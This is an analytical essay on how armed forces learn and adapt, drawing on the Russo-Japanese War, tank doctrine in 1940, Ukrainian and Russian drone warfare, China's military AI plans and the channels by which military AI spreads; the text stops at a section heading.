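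Remedies are hard to judge when a failure has several possible causes, and a unit that blames the wrong cause will fix the wrong problem. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists enemy jamming, friendly jamming, hills that block the signal and pilot error among the reasons small drones miss.

Good ideas also spread unevenly. A Small Wars Journal article describes how Ukrainian brigades pass on new jammer settings and ways to rig drones mainly by word of mouth, far faster than headquarters can write doctrine. But word of mouth reaches only people with the right contacts. Dyson calls it an "adaptation trap" when individuals and small groups learn but the wider organisation does not.

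Finally, armed forces forget what they have learned. The German army in the First World War and the British Eighth Army in the Second both had systems for collecting lessons, but these ended with the campaigns that produced them.

Theo Farrell, whom Dyson cites, thinks permanent offices for military learning reinforce existing routines. Dyson replies with research on Israel, where changes made in the field passed smoothly into doctrine and training, but one good example shows only that such offices can work. Defence-in-Depth's *Pathways to improve military learning* (2019) argues that databases and reporting channels achieve little in an organisation whose culture discourages experiment.

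### Fighting, watching and exercising

*Adaptation War* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, recommends that armed forces balance learning from their own activities with learning from foreign wars and exercises. Each source has a different weakness. Fighting shows a force how a real enemy responds, but soldiers die and the force learns mostly about that enemy. Watching someone else's war puts far fewer of its soldiers at risk, but the observer cannot choose what to see. In an exercise, a force can repeat and measure everything, but the opponent is a colleague guessing what an enemy would do.

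Two trials of the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, show how testing a drone on a range differs from using it in combat. In 2024 the drone flew successfully at a Ukrainian test range while seven jammers chosen by the organisers were running. It was tested against the jammers Russia was using only when Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back coordinates for a rocket strike.

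### The observers of 1904–05

The Russo-Japanese War is a good test of learning by watching, because every great power sent officers to observe it. By April 1904, two months after the fighting began, 34 of them had gathered in Tokyo to accompany the Japanese armies, according to Roads to the Great War (2020). They later saw trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and heavy artillery in use, ten years before the First World War.

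Towle writes in *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War* that the British put more effort into watching this war than into any other foreign campaign. They published three official histories and a series of observers' reports. But the observers quarrelled over who should go to the front, and the Japanese told them little. General Montagu Gerard wrote some of the best reports from the Russian side, but he died during the campaign and the army never published them.

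Many observers found what they expected to find. Captain Pakenham, who watched the naval battles from the Japanese fleet, believed that each gun crew should aim for itself, and he reported that Japanese fire became more accurate once the ship abandoned central control. Most army observers saw that cavalry fought mainly on foot, but they blamed poor horsemen or unsuitable ground instead of concluding that modern firepower had made the cavalry charge suicidal.

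Admiral Fisher, who was then planning HMS Dreadnought, used Pakenham's reports just as selectively. He accepted the evidence that future battles would take place at very long range and rejected the advice on aiming. The First World War showed that he was right on both points. A lesson that suits someone's existing beliefs may still be correct, and no one could tell from the war in Manchuria which officer had chosen better.

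Kenda compares how five armies responded to the use of machine guns in the Russo-Japanese War. Germany did the most. In 1906 its General Staff published two pamphlets on the war, underlining passages about machine guns stopping Japanese assaults. By 1908 every German infantry regiment had its own company of six machine guns. But the German army had already begun to use machine guns in both attack and defence before the war, so this lesson fitted what it already believed. It resisted the conclusion that defenders might now have the advantage. General Alfred von Schlieffen urged his soldiers never to let an attack come to a standstill, as attacks had in Manchuria.

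The military historian Rob Citino argues on HistoryNet that the generals of 1914 had studied the Russo-Japanese War closely and saw that the side which kept attacking had won. He calls it "laughable" to say they had missed its lessons. At Nanshan in May 1904, Japanese infantry charged a fortified hill nine times, lost nearly 5,000 men and took it. Nordlund (2013) adds that the story of unlearned lessons dates from after 1918, when writers such as B. H. Liddell Hart already knew how the First World War had gone.

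Citino argues persuasively that officers noticed the firepower in the Russo-Japanese War. They had more trouble judging what it meant. Japan may have won because attacks work despite heavy casualties, or because Russian commanders kept retreating from positions they could have held. Citino's account of the battles gives some support to the second explanation. A single war, with one attacker and one defender, did not give officers enough evidence to tell which explanation was right.

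### How Ukraine learned to use small drones

Ukraine's senior officers were slow to accept small drones, though the country is now known for adapting quickly. Soldiers and civilian volunteers first brought commercial models to the front. Illya Sekirin, a volunteer pilot who has advised the Ukrainian general staff, writes in the Modern War Institute journal that many generals dismissed them as toys until about the second half of 2023. Oleksii Reznikov, defence minister for much of that period, called them "wedding drones". Attitudes changed as American aid declined in late 2023 and units needed a substitute for artillery shells.

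Sekirin blames inertia, which he says also explains why the general staff has not adopted his own plan to mass tens of thousands of drones on a narrow stretch of front. The staff may simply think the plan would not work. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the staff is being stubborn or has good reason to reject the plan until somebody tries it.

Ukraine was also slower than Russia to field fibre-optic drones in large numbers. These trail a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands, so jamming cannot cut the link. HCSS's *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (2026), a Dutch study based on 28 interviews in Kyiv, reports that Ukrainian units have since made increasing use of them, although the cable limits their range and movement.

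Ukraine's strength is that the people who notice a problem are in close contact with those who can fix it. Engineers work close to front-line units and send out software updates during the fighting. Charities such as Come Back Alive raise money for a particular need within days, and the government's Brave1 programme moves civilian technology into combat use within weeks. ZIR System, a company that makes target-recognition kits, asks new pilots what gave them trouble and changes the product accordingly.

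Units also earn points for strikes they document on video, and can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace, Brave1 Market. The scheme speeds up two steps of the loop, because the videos help to show which weapons work and the orders spread successful designs to other units. But it is biased towards units that already do well, since they can buy more, and video records a burning vehicle far better than an attack that never happened because the enemy stayed under cover.

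Armed forces can also use combat footage to train AI. Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available image-recognition models on front-line data, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Ukraine's military selects relevant data from its own collection and lets companies train models on it in a protected environment. It also uses a platform called Avengers, which by September 2024 was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Because both sides use decoys and change their camouflage, developers have to keep retraining the models.

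This decentralised system has drawbacks. Workshops build to different standards, much as Ripley feared, and fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone can take up to a month of manual adjustment. Ukraine's army also grew from 20 brigades to more than 100, according to the U.S. Army's *Ukraine’s battlefield innovations reshape global military thinking*, so good ideas have to reach far more units. Ukraine has responded with some central control. It requires new drones to send data to a shared digital map, and a doctrine from the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2025) sets up a formal lessons-learned system modelled on NATO's.

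Formal doctrine has trouble keeping up with fast-changing technology. If headquarters takes three months to write and distribute a manual on a drone that stays effective for six weeks, the manual is out of date before anyone reads it. Training can adapt faster. The Lowy Institute describes Ukrainian units rotating between the front and rear-area training, so that people who have just used a tactic teach it to others.

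### What AI guidance adds

AI guidance modules add last-mile targeting to ordinary drones. One made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law consists of a camera and a small computer board, and costs about $50 to $100. After the pilot finds a target and flips a switch, one algorithm follows the target in the video while another flies the drone towards it.

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500 and the navigation module adds $100, each hit would cost about $3,300 in drones without the module, at a 15 per cent success rate, and $800 with it, at 75 per cent.

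The estimate comes from interviews rather than a controlled trial. Bondar writes that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but some of those companies sell the modules. Going from 15 to 75 per cent is also a fivefold increase, which does not quite match her summary that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed.

The saving also depends on pilot skill. Bondar reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the module. At 40 per cent, each hit costs $1,250, so the module would cut the cost per hit by about a third instead of three quarters. A hit also does not always destroy the tank, because the guidance usually gets the drone to the tank without choosing its weakest part.

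The modules were rare when she wrote. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By August 2026, Steckler found that many FPV drones included some AI but most were still only as effective as their pilots. This finding is hard to reconcile with a general success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, unless Russian countermeasures have reduced the benefit or the best modules have remained scarce.

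Even a smaller improvement would make learning easier. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Developers can copy a software improvement to every compatible module, whereas a pilot's skill has to pass from one person to the next. Encryption also slows the enemy's learning. Bondar writes that Russia can copy a Ukrainian drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy the encrypted software.

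### Russia's ability to scale

Wheat and Kirichenko contrast Ukraine's network of volunteers and small firms with Russia's centralised production. Russia copies the most successful Ukrainian ideas on an industrial scale. It can build hundreds of long-range drones a day, and around the city of Pokrovsk it reportedly had ten times as many drones as Ukraine.

The specialist drone unit Rubicon, a lead agent in Lopez's terms, shows how Russia spreads a method that works. The Moscow-based centre develops technology and also fights. Its crews attack supply routes 10 to 20 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines, hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and guide small infantry teams forward. It also trains other units, which is helping Russia expand its drone formations from companies to battalions. A single organisation can therefore notice a problem, test a remedy and teach it to others.

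The Lancet, an attack drone that circles until it finds a target, improved through repeated use in combat. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that its manufacturer responds within weeks when operators complain about its range or warhead. The paper cites trackers that recorded about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024, and puts the cost of each Lancet at $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 per cent, but like the estimate for Ukraine's guidance modules, that figure comes from people with a reason to make the weapon look good.

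Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and the Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* describes a hybrid Russian system in which the defence ministry's research institutes work alongside volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers. It is therefore too simple to call Russia slow and centralised, and Ukraine has meanwhile become more centralised. The clearest remaining difference is in how the two countries spread new ideas, where Russia benefits from larger factories and a unit whose job includes training the rest of its forces.

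### Does scarcity help?

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst and combat veteran, compares three models and argues that Russia has adopted military AI better than richer Western forces because of the constraints it faces.

The Western model aims to meet rules on safety, law and accountability before a weapon enters service, so a programme typically takes five to ten years. Russia's model accepts unreliable weapons and improves them in combat. China's model combines commercial technology with central direction and, he thinks, draws on the strengths of the other two. He treats Ukraine as a separate case, a wartime system that depends on an existential threat and that no state could reproduce in peacetime.

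Ruzic thinks scarcity helps an armed force when it makes the force care about speed and cost, but he accepts that it does harm when it cuts the force off from essential technology or talent. He proposes judging weapons by "cost-per-effect", the total cost of a programme divided by the results it achieves in battle. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one.

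The measure is useful, but the tenfold difference depends on the assumption that a Reaper destroys 100 targets. A Reaper that destroyed 1,000 would match the Lancet on this measure. The example also leaves out what the Reaper's cameras contribute, the price of its missiles and the cost of the separate drone that often finds the Lancet's targets.

A bigger problem is that Russia and Ukraine are at war as well as short of equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's rapid progress partly to existential need. To separate the effects of scarcity from those of war, one would also have to look at poor forces at peace and rich forces at war.

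| | At war | At peace |
|---|---|---|
| Short of resources | Russia and Ukraine since 2022 adapt within weeks or months | The Irish army of the 1930s kept a small conventional force that could not have stopped a British invasion |
| Well supplied | The US Navy of 1941–45 made carriers the centre of its fleet | The Pentagon's Replicator initiative delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands |

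Four chosen cases cannot prove much, but in these the forces at war learned quickly whether they were rich or poor. Greater resources also help with the later steps of the learning loop. Russia can mass-produce what works largely because it has far more resources than Ukraine.

Ruzic's treatment of China further weakens the case for scarcity. He thinks China has plentiful resources and adopts technology quickly, which implies that a force can make the right choices without being poor. He admits that his evidence is indirect, since outsiders cannot see how China's institutions work. He also cites Replicator as proof that the Pentagon can move from concept to fielding within 24 months, although the program missed that target.

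It is still plausible that forces learn faster when they value speed and low cost and can test weapons against a real enemy. This narrower claim does not depend on scarcity.

### Whether wartime learning lasts

By 1914 the British army had lost much of what it had learned about infantry formations in the Boer War of 1899–1902. It had adopted wider spacing during that war, after accurate rifle fire caused heavy losses among closely packed troops. Several British observers of the Russo-Japanese War later confirmed the lesson, reporting that both armies in Manchuria had also spread out. Conservative officers nevertheless argued that Japan had won through courage and outflanking marches, and Towle writes that their view gradually prevailed as the war receded.

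Ukraine may also forget what it has learned. Many of its engineers are volunteers, and people accept risks and shortcuts in war that they would refuse in peacetime. When the fighting stops, donations will probably fall and procurement rules tighten. Some of the knowledge should be easier to keep than it was in 1905, because Ukraine has stored years of combat video and trained models on it.

Specific lessons about drones go out of date within months, whether or not the fighting stops. The arrangement that produced them is more valuable to keep, because pilots talk directly to engineers and can buy what they ask for. A peacetime army could preserve this arrangement by continuing to test drones against its own best jammers, though it would no longer see how an enemy responds.

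### Learning from Ukraine without fighting

Western forces had an early warning in 2020, when Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to defeat Armenia. Wheat and Kirichenko recall that many analysts explained the result by Armenia's outdated air defences and treated the war as a regional affair. These analysts reasoned much like the officers who blamed poor cavalry in 1905. They were partly right, since Armenia's defences were weak and ordinary artillery caused many of the losses, but observers often give too much weight to a real cause.

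Today's observers can have financial interests as well as beliefs. HCSS reports that drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of combat losses. Schmidt (2025), a former chief executive of Google, attributes 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80 per cent of Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones. He discloses that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. The figures cover different things, so both could be true, but an army deciding how much artillery to keep needs to know which one it is using.

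Europe has learned slowly despite its close ties to Ukraine. When Russian decoy drones entered Polish airspace in autumn 2025, defenders fired rockets costing $1.2 million each at them. HCSS estimates that at least 90 per cent of European investment in developing and buying weapons still goes to systems such as tanks, frigates and fighter jets. Ryan argues in *The Systemic Learning Disorder in Western Military Institutions* that the problem extends across Western armed forces because they are attached to existing ideas, misunderstand foreign wars, draw misleading lessons and fail to keep applying the useful ones.

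Companies have done better. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the X10D, a drone that can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Since July 2025 the Test in Ukraine programme has invited other foreign manufacturers to try their weapons in combat. German contractors already use battlefield reports to update their software.

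Not every lesson will suit every force. Wheat and Kirichenko warn that expensive weapons and rapid manoeuvre might still be effective in a short war, or in one where one side has overwhelming conventional superiority. An island state expecting a naval war needs different drones from an army defending a 1,200-kilometre land front.

A manufacturer's visit to Ukraine can improve its product, but it doesn't teach an army how to use it. Germany's army can receive a drone with the latest Ukrainian software and still not know how many pilots a battalion needs, where to place them or how to protect them from enemy drones. Its soldiers would have to work that out in exercises, preferably against Ukrainians playing the enemy.

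## Doctrine, culture and the interests of the services

Armed forces with similar equipment can fight very differently, as Germany and France did in 1940, when Germany won in six weeks. Some scholars attribute these differences to the demands of civilian politicians, and others to how senior officers manage careers, to national culture, or to a ruler's fear of a coup.

### Politicians, officers, culture and coups

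In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, first published in 1984, Posen (2014) compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argues that officers rarely change their way of fighting on their own, because they value predictable routines. Politicians mostly leave them alone in quiet times. When a powerful enemy appears, politicians examine their generals' plans more closely and may force them to change, often using ideas from a maverick officer. In Britain, for example, ministers moved money from bombers to fighters in the late 1930s to strengthen air defence, although many air force leaders preferred bombers.

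In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen argues that lasting change in peacetime comes from inside a service. Respected senior officers see that the world has changed and form a new theory of how to win. They turn this theory into new tasks, then create promotion paths so that officers who do them well can reach high rank. The US Navy's aviators gained such a path in 1926, when a new law reserved command of aircraft carriers for them. Such change is slow because a young officer takes decades to become an admiral. Small Wars Journal calls Posen's account top-down and Rosen's bottom-up, though in Rosen's account the change starts with officers at the top of their service.

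In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the political scientist Dima Adamsky asks why the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel understood precision-guided weapons and the sensors that direct them differently. American companies led in building the technology, but Soviet theorists concluded about a decade earlier than most American officers that it would transform war. Israel used it early in combat but wrote little theory about it. Adamsky attributes these differences to habits of thought: Soviet officers looked for the overall pattern, Americans solved separate technical problems, and Israelis improvised. Horowitz warns that cultural arguments can become circular, a criticism also made of his own theory.

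In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge studies rulers who fear their own officers. Such rulers promote people for loyalty, restrict training, keep decisions at the top and discourage units from talking to one another. These measures make it harder to organise a coup, but also to coordinate tanks, infantry and artillery in battle. Iraq's army had plenty of tanks in its war with Iran but fought poorly for years. After a serious defeat in 1986, Saddam Hussein let selected units train intensively and gave their commanders more freedom. Those units won major battles in 1988.

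### Tanks in 1940

Counts of tank strength in 1940 vary. In *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, Doughty puts the German total at 2,439, excluding command vehicles, and the French total at about the same. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front alone. Many German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a 20-millimetre gun. About nine tenths of the German army still moved on foot, by rail or with horses.

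The armies differed more in what they wanted tanks to do and how they grouped them.

| | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role of tanks | Lead fast attacks, with other arms keeping up | Support the infantry's advance | Win battles largely on their own |
| Who controlled them | A separate armoured command from 1934 | The artillery until 1928, then mainly the infantry | The separate Royal Tank Corps |
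| Armoured divisions in May 1940 | Ten, the first three dating from 1935 | Three light ones, the first dating from 1933, and three heavy ones formed that year | One on its way to France and one in Egypt |

The German army developed its doctrine before it had the tanks. After 1918 its chief, General Hans von Seeckt, set up 57 committees to study the war. Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army* says they involved 400 officers, a tenth of the officer corps. Seeckt asked the committees what new situations had arisen, how well the army's old views had worked, what it had learned from using new weapons and which problems remained unsolved. The resulting manual of 1921 emphasised movement, initiative by junior leaders and cooperation between different arms.

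After running exercises in 1931 and 1932, General Oswald Lutz, the inspector of motorised troops, concluded that the army should make its infantry faster instead of holding tanks to walking pace. The panzer divisions therefore combined tanks with motorised infantry and artillery, and radios helped them to coordinate. By the time they attacked France, they had exercised for more than four years and fought a campaign in Poland.

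*A Clash of Military Cultures* describes France as the clear leader in tanks and motor vehicles in the 1920s. France also formed a mechanised cavalry division two years before the first panzer divisions. But French officers had concluded from their victories in 1918 that troops could advance only behind massed and closely coordinated firepower. In this "methodical battle", the infantry and artillery set the pace. The army did not form its heavy armoured divisions until January 1940, so they had less than four months to train.

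Doctrine was only one cause of the French defeat. The French high command sent some of its best mobile divisions towards the Netherlands, while seven of the ten panzer divisions came through the Ardennes, far to the south. Hitler had approved the Ardennes plan only in February, and most German generals thought it reckless. Most French tanks had no radio. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Germany's new form of war* that Germany had only a slight advantage in the air, which it gained by risking its whole air force in the first assault.

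Germany won, but it lost more than 800 tanks, about a third of those it started with. In *Two Lectures*, Murray (2002) warns that historians who work backwards from the German breakthrough easily find reasons for it and leave out the uncertainties and accidents. If the French had kept their mobile reserve behind the Ardennes, the same German doctrine might have failed.

### How Britain changed too much

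Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that an innovation is most likely to reduce a force's fighting power when the force's commitments are growing and its resources are shrinking. Officers in that position, he argues, gamble on an untested capability and give up older ones to fund it. His account of British tank development is almost the opposite of the well-known story, in which conservative generals ignored the country's tank pioneers and Britain suffered for it in the Second World War.

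In the 1920s, the British army had a larger empire to guard than before 1914, but fewer soldiers and less money. A small force almost entirely of tanks seemed to offer a cheap way to handle both European wars and colonial revolts. The army's chief, George Milne, backed the idea.

Exercises gave several warnings. In 1927 an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and reached the objective before the army's experimental mechanised force. In 1934 an infantry division used mines and anti-tank guns to block the retreat of a mobile force built around tanks. Kuo recounts that tank officers blamed the commander instead of the concept. The last British armoured division designed before the war had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

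In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British forces usually outnumbered the Germans in tanks, artillery and infantry but performed poorly. Their tanks often attacked anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery to deal with them. Skilled German leadership is another possible explanation, but Kuo replies that it stayed much the same while British results improved in late 1942. By then, though, the British also had a much larger advantage in numbers and better American tanks, so it is hard to tell how much restoring older methods helped. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, points out that Posen also did not treat innovation as good in itself.

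### Testing the explanations on tanks

German officers had worked out the main ideas behind the panzer divisions before Hitler took power in January 1933, though Posen is right that Hitler's support mattered, since his government paid for the divisions. French politicians faced a growing German threat but did not force their army to change in time. Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, proposed a professional armoured force in 1934, but many politicians distrusted a professional army too much to support the proposal.

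Rosen's emphasis on careers fits Germany, where tank officers had their own command, and France, where they answered to other branches. It fits Britain less well, because British tank officers had their own corps and a sympathetic chief but used both to pursue a flawed idea. A separate career path protects a new way of fighting from its rivals but may also keep out useful criticism.

Culture helps explain why German officers, who had long learned to act on their own initiative, saw tanks as a way to speed up a battle. It explains the timing of change less well, because France's military culture was much the same in 1933, when the French army formed a mechanised division, as in 1936, when its manuals still tied most tanks to the infantry.

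The Soviet Union is a better test of Talmadge's theory than any of these three countries. It formed mechanised corps in 1932, earlier than anyone else. In 1937 Stalin had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, their leading advocate, executed and began purging thousands of officers. The army broke up its tank corps in 1939 and had to start rebuilding them the next year. But Soviet officers had also drawn discouraging lessons from tank fighting in Spain, so Stalin's distrust was not the only cause of the breakup.

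### Which jobs a technology threatens

Horowitz expects armed forces to resist a technology most when it threatens high-status jobs rather than improving existing work. Project Maven displaced nobody powerful, but a combat drone can threaten the jobs of the pilots who lead an air force or a naval air arm. Horowitz describes the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, as relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft.

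He also cites the X-47B, an experimental jet drone that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy. In 2013 it took off from an aircraft carrier and landed on one by itself. Landing on a carrier is among the hardest tasks a naval pilot faces. In 2015 it refuelled in flight. The navy could have followed it with an autonomous strike aircraft, but in 2016 it decided to buy a tanker drone, now called the MQ-25, to refuel its crewed fighters.

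Horowitz sees the failure to fund the X-47B as bureaucratic resistance. The choice of a tanker fits that view, because it relieved fighter pilots of refuelling duty and left them the strike missions. But the navy had practical reasons too. The X-47B was a demonstrator, and a stealthy combat version would have cost much more to develop. Navy fighters were also using a large share of their flights to refuel one another. For these reasons, a service with no attachment to pilots might have made the same choice.

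### The Apache and the Shadow

The US Army's attempt to pair drones with helicopters is a clearer case, because the army had already seen the idea work. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters to hunt people who planted roadside bombs. Its commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that the share of missions that killed the enemy without American casualties rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. This is a commander's account and not a controlled comparison, but the result was promising enough to follow up.

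Steckler (2026) writes in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* that Ball's soldiers succeeded by experimenting. They modified their drones during the deployment and used them, for example, to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach. Ball passed on his lessons, but army leaders kept drones in a supporting role.

From 2014 the army put Apaches and unarmed RQ-7 Shadow drones under the same command, mainly to replace a scout helicopter it was retiring. The Shadow was familiar and cheaper than an armed drone. But it was as loud as a lawnmower, needed a runway, took off too slowly to keep up with the Apaches and could not fly in winds they handled routinely. Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they went to the Middle East.

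The drone crews also had less status. Apache pilots were officers and warrant officers with long flight training, while drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay. The warrant officers who led drone platoons did not need experience operating drones. The army had created a new task without the promotion path that Rosen considers essential. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, the head of the army's aviation centre, called teaming critical to future fighting. That year he also warned against buying too many drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

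Steckler served in one of the squadrons that tried to make the pairing work. His unit was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in an exercise arranged around the Shadow's limits. The army named the unit the best aviation battalion of 2021. Officers who questioned the project faced superiors who blamed poor results on weak leadership or lack of effort. The army finally ended the programme in 2025.

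The Shadow would have caused trouble in any army. The methods of 2006 might also have failed against an enemy with modern air defences, which Iraqi insurgents lacked. But the army itself chose an unsuitable drone, gave it to its less experienced crews and persisted for a decade. The pairing worked badly because of technical faults, but culture and incentives better explain why the army kept it for so long.

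The army's priorities have since changed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack* reports that the army has cut half of the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade and is giving drones a larger role. Steckler wants the Pentagon to pay the displaced aviators to move into drone units. That would bring in people who understand airspace and give some of the people with the most to lose a reason to support the change.

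Officers disagree about whether drones need their own branch. The Modern War Institute recommends one, to avoid the disputes between branches that held back French tanks. A second article in War Room (2026) warns against treating drones either as a wholly independent arm or as tools for other arms, and says the US Army made both mistakes with aircraft and tanks. The British tank enthusiasts are a good example of the danger of independence, and the Shadow drone shows the danger of subordination. A drone branch that had to train regularly with infantry and artillery might avoid both dangers.

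### China's plan for "intelligentised" war

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has written extensively about AI in war but has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes three overlapping phases in the PLA's modernisation. Mechanisation brought vehicles and aircraft, and informatisation linked forces through networks. "Intelligentisation" would add AI so that commanders could understand a battle, decide and strike faster than the enemy.

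The Soviet theorists Adamsky studied also described a new kind of war before their country could fight it. China has a much stronger civilian industry to draw on than the Soviet Union did. Its policy of military-civil fusion directs universities, laboratories and private companies towards military needs and lowers the barriers that keep newer suppliers out of defence work.

A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, examined 2,857 AI-related PLA contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes were the main suppliers, but many less traditional vendors also won contracts. Buying from a wide range of companies is a strength. The notices do not show whether units use what the PLA buys, so they are evidence only for the first step, announcement.

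More recent evidence suggests the PLA is moving from buying to testing. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A parade in Beijing that September included uncrewed ground vehicles and four-legged "robot wolves". State television later showed such robots moving ahead of troops in a landing drill, and in January 2026 it reported a trial in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones.

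Parades and televised drills show what the PLA wants others to see. Training against an enemy's AI may reveal more, because it prepares soldiers for things to go wrong. Steckler cites reports that Chinese soldiers are practising "counter-AI warfare", in which they learn to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. In April 2024 China also created an Information Support Force to run the networks that military AI depends on. This organisational change is a partial move towards the fourth step, though it does not show that combat units now fight differently.

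### Party control and central command

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands it. This lets him overrule the services in a way that no American defence secretary can. In reforms that began in 2015, he cut 300,000 posts and replaced seven army-dominated regional commands with five joint ones. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that the PLA was able to make major changes in strategy when the party's leaders were united. He finds that the leaders left the details to senior officers in those periods.

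But party control also takes time and discourages initiative. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and party committees make important decisions. Timothy Heath of RAND, an American research institute, argued in January 2025 that the PLA exists mainly to keep the party in power, and that political subjects take up as much as 40 per cent of its training time. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, then the PLA's second-ranking general. In January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general.

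Talmadge's theory suggests that officers in such a climate will avoid decisions that could later look disloyal. They may also hide failures, which would spoil the data AI systems learn from. But the PLA is not a typical case of her theory, because it holds large joint exercises that a ruler in constant fear of a coup would probably forbid.

AI might appeal to the party because it seems to allow faster decisions without more delegation. With decision-support software, a small and trusted headquarters could direct many units at once. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot assess a situation or make decisions. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, suggested in 2017 that such weaknesses could make the PLA more willing to rely on machines.

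That arrangement would suit a planned missile campaign, because staff can choose targets in advance and communications are likely to work at the start. It would suit a landing on Taiwan much less, because jamming could cut units off from headquarters and leave a junior officer or an autonomous weapon to decide what to do. A party that distrusts its officers may not want to give software that authority either.

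Analysts disagree about how well China will adopt military AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers China's progress dangerous because doctrine, procurement and civilian industry all push AI into the armed forces. Jeffrey Ding, by contrast, has argued that China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than at producing it, which would weaken the civilian base that military-civil fusion relies on. Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown centre studied articles by Chinese defence experts and reported in 2024 that many of them worried about poor data, inadequate networks and AI systems that an enemy could deceive.

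China's purchases are good evidence that it can get AI products to its armed forces, but the worries of its own experts strongly suggest that using them in battle is harder. The experts were mostly writing before the latest models appeared, so some of the technical problems may have eased. Better models would do less to solve the problem of commanders being afraid to report that an exercise went badly.

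## How military AI crosses borders, and what can slow it

China's armed forces can buy much of their AI from Chinese companies, but few other states have an industry that could supply most of what their armed forces need. The others rely on foreign sources for what their own companies can't supply. The work left for them depends on whether they start with a research paper, a downloaded model or an imported drone.

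| Channel | What passes | What stays behind | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Computing power, practical experience | Weeks to months |
| Staff who move | Practical skill | Their colleagues and equipment | Depends on the job |
| Open-weight models | The whole trained model | Training data and methods | About three months behind the best public closed model |
| Distillation | Selected abilities | The breadth of the original | Two years or more in one Chinese military paper |
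| Chips and drone parts | Working hardware | The ability to make it | Days or weeks, longer through middlemen |
| Arms sales | A finished weapon, often with training | Source code, control of spare parts | Months |
| Transfer between allies | A working system and support | Control over changes to it | Six months for NATO's purchase of Maven |
| Captured weapons | The design, and proof that it works | Software, production methods | About three and a half years for the American copy of the Shahed |

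### Research and researchers

The United States cannot keep many AI methods to itself, because researchers publish them. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist, writes in a Modern War Institute article that the number of AI papers posted on the field's main open server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined techniques from Western research and rivalled the best American systems, even though export controls had limited the company's access to chips.

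DeepSeek did not need to recruit abroad to build its R1 model. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on it had attended Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. The share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Researchers also moved between countries less over those years, so AI methods probably now spread more through papers than through people changing countries.

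The tacit skills that papers leave out still spread through people. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) reports that African armed forces and armed groups appear to be acquiring Ukrainian know-how in adapting civilian drones. Dotterrer thinks the engineers who adapt a general model to a military task are hard to replace, because much of their knowledge is specific to one organisation and its problems.

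### Models that anyone can download

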